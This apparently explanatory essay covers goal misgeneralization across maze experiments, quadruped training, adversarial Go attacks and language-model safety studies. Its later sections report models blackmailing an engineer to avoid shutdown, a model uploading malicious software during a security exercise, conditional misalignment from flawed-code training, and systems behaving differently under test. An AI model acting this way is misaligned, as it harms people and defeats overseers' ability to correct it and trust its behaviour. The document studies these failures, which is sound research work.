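J_train(π) ≥ J*_train − ε

J_use(π) < J*_use − βC

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses no reward in non-distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the policy can lose at most 1, the whole reward, in each of them, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

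Suppose 1% of the training mazes distinguish the goals. The corner-seeking policy then loses at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in training. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, the training score can't rule this policy out. If every maze in use distinguishes the goals and C is 0.95, the same policy loses more than 0.95 in use. So a policy that scores 0.99 in training can score less than 0.05 in use, while another policy scores 1.00 in both.

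By these definitions, the corner-seeking policy loses more than αC in training, so it cannot be within ε of the best once αC reaches ε. With C at 0.95 and ε at 0.01, this happens when slightly over 1% of the mazes distinguish the goals. The danger therefore comes from the combination of imperfect training and too few such mazes, since perfect training would exclude the corner-seeking policy if any mazes distinguished the goals.

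The theorem shows that such a policy can pass training, but not that training will produce it. When two policies are nearly equal, which one training produces depends on what the network learns most easily.

### Training on high-regret levels

Regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, can be written with ξ now standing for a level:

regret(π, ξ) = [max over π′ of R(π′, ξ)] − R(π, ξ)

Minimax regret training has the same two-player form as the adversarial game for robots, but the adversary looks for levels with high regret:

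min over π of [max over ξ of regret(π, ξ)]

The second theorem states that any policy within ε of this minimum satisfies

J_use(π) ≥ J*_use − ε

for every possible mixture of the levels that the adversary can choose from. The values of α and β no longer matter.

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and in any mixture of levels. The corner-seeking policy cannot be that close to the minimum if it loses 0.95 in some maze, because the adversary would choose that maze every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that only minimax regret policies are safe against every possible shift between these levels.

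The guarantee weakens when the policy cannot observe everything relevant to its choice. In the earlier example of two walking gaits, a robot that must choose one gait without knowing the floor minimizes its worst-case regret by crouching. That regret is still 20, so the bound loosens by 20. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the policy reaches such a limit on all levels, the adversary presents only levels where regret cannot be reduced further, and learning can stall.

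### Why not simply minimize the reward?

Many adversaries that push robots receive the negative of the robot's reward. In a maze, such an adversary can easily succeed by walling off the cheese. The table applies both measures, without any discount for delay, to a policy that always goes to the corner.

| Position of the cheese | Most reward possible | Policy's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
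| Elsewhere, within reach | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third mazes are equally good choices for an adversary that minimizes reward, but the policy can learn only from the second. An adversary that maximizes regret always chooses the second. Training a policy to maximize its worst-case reward has the same weakness as the reward-minimizing adversary. If any maze is unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so a policy that ignores the cheese scores as well as one that finds it in every solvable maze.

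Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by giving their adversaries the negative of the policy's reward. In the corner maze, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels these adversaries collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly everywhere, including in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

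### Results in three mazes

The main experiments used three kinds of maze on a small grid:

- **Cheese in the Corner** is the running example.
- **Cheese on a Dish** puts the cheese and a dish on the same square in ordinary levels and on different squares in distinguishing ones. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and Chests** rewards opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a policy that values keys for themselves wastes time on them.

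The team varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each policy only on distinguishing levels. For domain randomization, they drew fresh levels from the mixture throughout training.

The adversary in these experiments is not a neural network. It is a program that keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two steps:

1. It draws new levels from the mixture, runs the current policy on them and estimates the regret in each. Levels with high estimates enter the store.
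2. It trains the policy on levels from the store and updates their estimates.

This method is called robust prioritized level replay. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the altered copies with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could move a wall or the mouse's starting point, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

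Under domain randomization, the policies pursued the proxy goal until a large enough share of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. That share was about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The policies remained competent. In the two cheese mazes, they still did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish in levels that distinguished the goals.

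Training on high-regret levels usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret values did well in all three mazes even at one distinguishing level in 100,000, the lowest share above zero. The adversary had filled its store with these rare levels, so the policy trained on them much more often than it would have from the mixture alone.

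If the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to find, and these methods failed as well. Even then, ACCEL succeeded if the team let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, so the range of levels an adversary can produce matters as much as its objective.

Even where training seemed to have worked, some policies still failed in certain cases. When the team kept one maze fixed and moved only the cheese, these policies reached it in most positions but not all. More advanced methods generally led to fewer of these failures.

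Extra computation does not explain the adversary's advantage. Runs with an adversary took about twice as long because the program also had to play levels just to estimate regret. But in Cheese on a Dish, the team extended domain randomization from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. At a share of 0.1%, the policy gradually stopped pursuing the dish, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares, domain randomization still did worse than most of the adversarial methods had after 200 million steps.

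The 1% and 10% thresholds depend on the details of the task. In Cheese on a Dish, the policy receives the maze as a stack of grids. Six of them mark the dish and only one marks the cheese, which makes the dish easier to learn. With one grid for each, all methods did fairly well even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding grids for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but hardly affected the adversarial methods. The adversary seems to have compensated for the network's preference for the wrong object without any information about which object was wrong.

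### When the regret estimate is wrong

An adversary can only select high-regret levels if it can estimate regret, and that requires knowing the most reward any policy could get. For these small mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it exactly. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that this is infeasible in complex environments, so practical methods use substitutes. The practical substitute in the maze experiments was

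estimated regret = highest reward ever obtained in the level − current average reward

This worked in both cheese mazes but not in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the estimate did worse than domain randomization. A policy rarely achieves a high reward by luck in a maze with only three chests, so the highest reward on record can be far below the best possible reward. Suppose a perfect policy could open three chests in a level, but no attempt has opened more than one, and the current policy opens one. Ignoring delay, the true regret is two chests but the estimate is zero, so the adversary discards levels that would correct the policy. ACCEL's flexibility made this worse because it could search more widely for levels that only looked promising.

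Researchers are still working on better regret estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). Another approach avoids regret and favours levels that the policy solves sometimes but not reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that nobody has studied whether this prevents goal misgeneralization. The approach might miss the worst cases, because levels where the policy never reaches the moved cheese would look too hard to be useful.

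Even exact regret depends on a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward also favours the true goal in the rare levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just those unusual cases. If the reward is wrong there, a good adversary makes matters worse by concentrating training on those levels. They also assume that the designer can create and train on levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy goal, but not that anyone knows the proxy goal in advance.

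If no level available before use distinguishes the intended goal from other goals, neither varied nor adversarial training can help, and the policy needs some other source of information. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies one option in CoinRun, training the agent to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help instead of acting.

### Goals that outlast later training

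Each policy so far was trained from scratch on a single task. If a policy already has a goal, later training may not replace it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in one or two stages to reach an object in randomly generated mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, and each stage used one combination, such as a red cross, as its goal. The 12 possible first goals and 8 possible second goals gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage policies.

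They then tested each policy in two-object mazes, which it had not encountered in training. They used 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Training did not determine what a policy should do when neither object was its goal, so its choices could have been erratic.

To test whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each policy and assumed that

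probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is a demanding assumption. If a policy chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C equally often, the formula requires it to choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The policies therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never been trained to reach.

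Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. A policy trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects. Colour was stronger in a similar earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, where a policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Policies seem to follow whichever feature stands out most to the network, so a designer cannot assume it will always be shape or always be colour.

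Across the two-stage policies, preferences from the first stage also survived the second. For example, a policy trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross developed a preference for crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the preference for the new one weak. A policy trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than a policy trained on the red cross alone.

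Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. The table shows an invented case in which the fixed level is 2 and all features start at 0 and have the same learning rate.

| Training goals, in order | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
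| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red, so it needs only one more point, which red and cross share equally. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this policy would more often choose the diamond, the shape from its earlier training.

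In the full model, features can be learned at different speeds and affect each other. Fitted to 298 policies, including 190 trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of the mazes, it matched the preferred object in 88% of clear cases. A version that included only the last stage of training matched it in 77%, and one that included both goals but not their order matched it in 87%. Earlier training therefore matters a good deal, but the order of the stages matters little on average. The main exception is when the two goals share a feature, because reversing the stages can then change the outcome considerably.

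Brown and Young trained each of these policies only once, using the same type of network and the same algorithm, PPO, for all of them. The many combinations partly make up for the lack of repeated runs, since the same pattern recurs with different colours and shapes.

The old preferences lasted because the policies in which Brown and Young measured persistence never encountered the old goal in the second stage. Those mazes contained only the new goal, so a policy that still preferred blue diamonds lost no reward. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no second-stage level distinguished the new goal from a mixture of old and new, so α in the first theorem was zero. If the mazes had contained both objects and rewarded only the new one, a policy that kept the old preference would have earned less reward.

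## How much can balance experiments tell us about learned goals?

A quadruped that stays up on ice, under a heavy load and against an adversary has a skill that works well outside its training conditions. The same training produced its goal, but we can infer that the goal will also hold up only if the varied conditions tested what the robot was aiming for as well as its balance, which standard push training hardly does.

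### What can a walking policy want?

A walking policy has little opportunity to learn a goal of its own. The target velocity is an input that an operator can change at any moment, and the designers fix the reward before training begins. From that reward, the policy learns to move the body at whatever velocity the input specifies. That velocity is the policy's goal only in the weak sense that the policy returns to it after a disturbance.

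Much of this goal's stability comes from the reward. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a policy for the Unitree Go1 that receives three numbers for the commanded motion and eight more for the style of walking, such as stepping frequency, body height and stance width. They were concerned that penalties for poor style could outweigh the task reward, so that the robot would abandon its task or end the episode early. Instead of subtracting the penalties, they used them to scale the task reward:

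reward = task reward × exp(0.02 × style score)

The style score is at most zero, and a score of −50 leaves the robot with 37% of its task reward. The total reward can never be negative, and a robot with perfect style earns nothing if it makes no progress on the task. This reward design protects command tracking without any pushes.

### Why do pushes rarely test the goal?

Domain randomization changes how the world responds to the robot's movements but not which outcomes earn reward, yet it can still rule out some proxy goals. Suppose a policy learned to swing its legs at the rate that normally gives 1 m/s, rather than to move at 1 m/s. On a slippery floor its feet slide, the body reaches perhaps 0.7 m/s, and the robot loses 30% of its velocity reward. Varying friction in training therefore penalizes a proxy that depends on a particular floor. It doesn't penalize the proxy of following marked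 paths, because in that example the path and the command agree on every training surface.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is about training AI systems to report honestly what they know, but one of its results applies to training in general. In the paper, a training environment is ambiguous between the intended reward U and another reward Ũ if both have the same set of best policies in every training condition. If a training method may return any policy that is best in all those conditions, it may return one that pursues a very different Ũ elsewhere. The result does not give the probability of getting such a policy. Adding floors, loads and shoves removes the ambiguity only if U and Ũ have different sets of best policies in at least one of the new conditions.

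A walking policy learns to follow commands because the commands vary during training. Margolis and Agrawal draw new commands within each episode, so a robot that always walks forwards soon loses reward. The A1 that trained with its turning command fixed at zero could ignore that command without losing reward.

### A proposed experiment

A proposed experiment would train a simulated quadruped with the usual random commands, but occasionally a rope would pull its body backwards with a steady 40 N for several seconds. The command would be zero whenever the rope pulled. Two rules would then earn the same reward in training: always follow the command, or stay put when pulled and follow the command otherwise.

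In the test, the operator commands the robot to walk forward at 0.5 m/s while the rope pulls on it. A robot with the intended goal leans into the rope and walks, while one with the proxy goal stands in place and still receives 37% of the velocity reward. Neither falls, so counting falls would not distinguish them.

A robot that stands still might be unable to walk against the rope. Doing so should be possible, because the robot of Wang, Yang and colleagues could keep walking under steady forces of up to 70 N. To check this for each policy, the experimenters could train it briefly with the rope and a walking command together. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, a policy that began to walk much sooner than one trained from scratch would count as having already had the skill.

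The experiment would compare narrow and wide training ranges for mass, friction and sudden pushes. It would also vary the share of rope episodes that include a walking command, using 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If practice at balancing keeps goals stable, robots trained on wide ranges should obey the command more often during rope episodes, even if no training episode combined the rope with the command. If only the combined episodes matter, wide ranges should prevent falls but not change whether the robots walk or stand.

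Training runs may differ in outcome, so each of the eight combinations would need perhaps 20 runs. At the 20 minutes per run that Rudin and colleagues reported, all 160 runs would take about 53 hours on one graphics card. A later version could let an adversary choose the combinations of pull and command by regret, as in the mazes.

### Behaviours that are equally good in training

The case for connecting balance to learned goals starts with underspecification, a problem that affects both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training conditions. These models may behave very differently under other conditions, and the training process cannot select the right one.

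D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a bad solution scores better in training. One program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks improved its training score, so a second program trained in the same way should have the same fault. With underspecification, two models trained in the same way can have different faults, because arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which solution each model learns. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

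*Walk These Ways* shows something similar in a quadruped. Margolis and Agrawal trained their policy only on flat ground, then tested its gaits in simulation on randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high. They compared it with a policy that had no prescribed gait. Pronking is jumping with all four feet at once, and bounding is alternating between the front and hind legs. The table gives velocity reward as a share of the maximum and average survival time as a share of 10 seconds.

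| Gait | Velocity reward, flat | Velocity reward, platforms | Survival, flat | Survival, platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Pacing | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Pronking | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Bounding | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| No prescribed gait | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The robot survives perfectly with every gait on flat ground, so survival there gives no reason to prefer one. On the platforms, the gaits rank differently on survival time and on how well the robot follows the command. The robot follows the command best when pronking, but pronking ties for the shortest survival. It follows the command worst when pacing, although it survives almost as long as when trotting.

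The real Go1 showed similar trade-offs. With a wide stance and low steps, it withstood shoves to its legs that it could not withstand in its sprinting gait. It needed high steps for stairs and a fast rhythm to sprint on slippery ground. Margolis and Agrawal let a human operator choose the gait and adjust it while the robot was walking.

Goals can be underspecified as well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave language models documents about their intended character before training them to behave well. Two models given the same training in good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had received.

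Balance and goals can therefore fail for the same reason, and finding conditions where the candidate behaviours differ, then training in them, may help with both. But conditions that distinguish ways of balancing won't necessarily distinguish goals. Margolis and Agrawal's gaits all pursue the same commanded velocity by different means. Training on platforms would favour the gaits that cope with platforms, but a robot could learn to cross them perfectly while following the wrong command.

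### More skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

Better skill may even make a wrong goal more damaging. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with a policy that plans using two learned models. One predicts each action's outcome, and the other predicts the reward for that outcome. Improving the first model should make the policy more competent in new situations. But if the second model is biased, the policy plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

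A hypothetical delivery robot follows marked paths even when its operator commands it to leave them, and it falls on 40% of its trips over rough ground. Push training reduces the falls to 2%. When commanded to leave the path on rough ground, the robot now reaches the wrong place on 98% of trips instead of 60%, although its goal has not changed.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when the goal is wrong. In that case, push training seems more likely to be ineffective than harmful, since nothing in their argument implies that practice at balancing makes a goal worse. Their argument leaves out one benefit of such training, which is that a wrong goal is easier to detect in a robot that stays up than in one that falls before anyone can see where it was heading. Someone still has to measure where the robot goes.

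The two-model policy is also a simplification. A standard walking policy is a single network with no separate part for predicting reward, so an engineer cannot improve its predictions separately from its goal. The rope experiment would show whether one can nevertheless change without the other in practice.

### Repaired Go programs

Outside robotics, the board game Go offers the most thorough test of whether repairs generalize. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that won 97% of its games against one version. The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo misjudged how safe such a group was. The adversary was otherwise weak and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs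 without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already built the first by adding positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and the program took turns learning. For the third, they trained a new program with a different type of network, in case the old type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. In the games below, the defended programs used 65,536 search steps per move, about a thousand times what KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

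| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. All three adversaries won with variants of the ring attack that differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly every earlier adversary, but training the last one took only 26% as much computing as training the program it attacked. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

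This resembles the one-sided repair of the simple quadruped policy, although the repaired competition policy did withstand a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think training on enough different attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

The Go results are only weak evidence about learned goals, however. KataGo was presumably still playing to win and misjudged the position, which makes its losses capability failures. The results are still a warning about adversarial training. If it leaves close variants of a known weakness in place when the goal is not in doubt, designers should not expect a few rounds of it to remove every proxy goal.

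### Safety training that held only in chat

Language models provide more direct evidence about learned goals, because their developers train them to refuse some actions that would help them complete a task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. This had been enough when models mostly chatted, but it did not carry over well when they acted on their own through software tools.

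The obvious fix was to train on scenarios like those in the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Even training that led to good results on the test scenarios barely improved results on a broader set of checks. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without substantially reducing it elsewhere.

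In a different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had no opportunity to misbehave. This set matched the best results from the test-like scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and it led to better behaviour in the broader checks.

Another of their experiments complicates the case against randomization. When the team added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary chats containing harmful requests, behaviour in the agent scenarios improved somewhat faster during training. The users' requests stayed the same, so this was partly a variation in surroundings, like a change of floor for a robot. It probably helped because training already rewarded refusing over complying in each chat, and the new surroundings kept the model from associating refusal with plain chat. Similarly, in the rope experiment,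 wide randomization might help the robot obey its command once a few episodes combine the rope with a walking command, even if randomization does nothing without those episodes.

Mixing in good examples can also hide a fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and code with deliberate security flaws. Training on such code alone makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations too. With 20% flawed code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as code. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the flawed code did not fully remove the effect either. Dubiński and colleagues note that a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues also found context-dependent misconduct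 in a model after further training from human feedback.

Good behaviour can also generalize. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model its usual training but mixed in a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one trained for equally long without this material. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other fields, and the model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile instructions.

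This is the best evidence here that training can make something like a goal both broad and durable. But the training rewarded the desired traits directly, in situations designed to put them under pressure. The equivalent for a walking robot is practice at obeying commands when that is difficult, rather than practice at not falling. Another limitation is that both companies were testing their own models.

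### How far does the comparison reach?

The most obvious difference between a walking policy and a language model is size. Margolis and Agrawal's policy has roughly a million weights, judging by the layer sizes they give, whereas large language models have billions. The ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe does not depend on size, and KataGo was vulnerable despite its great strength. But size may affect how widely a model applies what it learns. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model could apply honesty learned in medical conversations to other subjects, presumably because it already had some general notion of honesty. A walking policy receives commands along with its sensor readings, but it has probably learned no comparable general notion of obedience. Narrow repairs in quadrupeds may therefore be a poor guide to how narrowly a large model would learn.

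Planning is a deeper difference. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. The Go1 policy turns the last 0.6 seconds of readings and commands into joint targets, and nothing in its design compares possible futures. Goal misgeneralization arguably needs no planning, however. The CoinRun policy ran past the coin competently whether or not it represented the end of the level as an aim, and Friedl and colleagues likewise define a wrong goal by what the policy achieves. That is a reason to test robots for proxy goals, but the dangers are not equal, because a planner might find new ways to pursue a wrong goal, while a walking policy is mostly limited to movements close to those it practised.

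A language model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The developers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library while repeatedly stating that nothing around it was real, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Nothing in the tests before its release had suggested misconduct this severe.

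Anthropic then tested models on recreated elements of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the replay implies for real conditions.

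A system can behave differently under test even if, like every quadruped policy, it doesn't reason about whether it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues mention simple digital organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards, and the models of Dubiński and colleagues behaved differently when only the format changed. A walking policy could likewise respond to a regular feature of the laboratory, such as a rope that always pulls from behind. Experimenters can deal with that by varying the direction, strength and timing of the pull, but this may not be enough for a model that can work out the purpose of an experiment.
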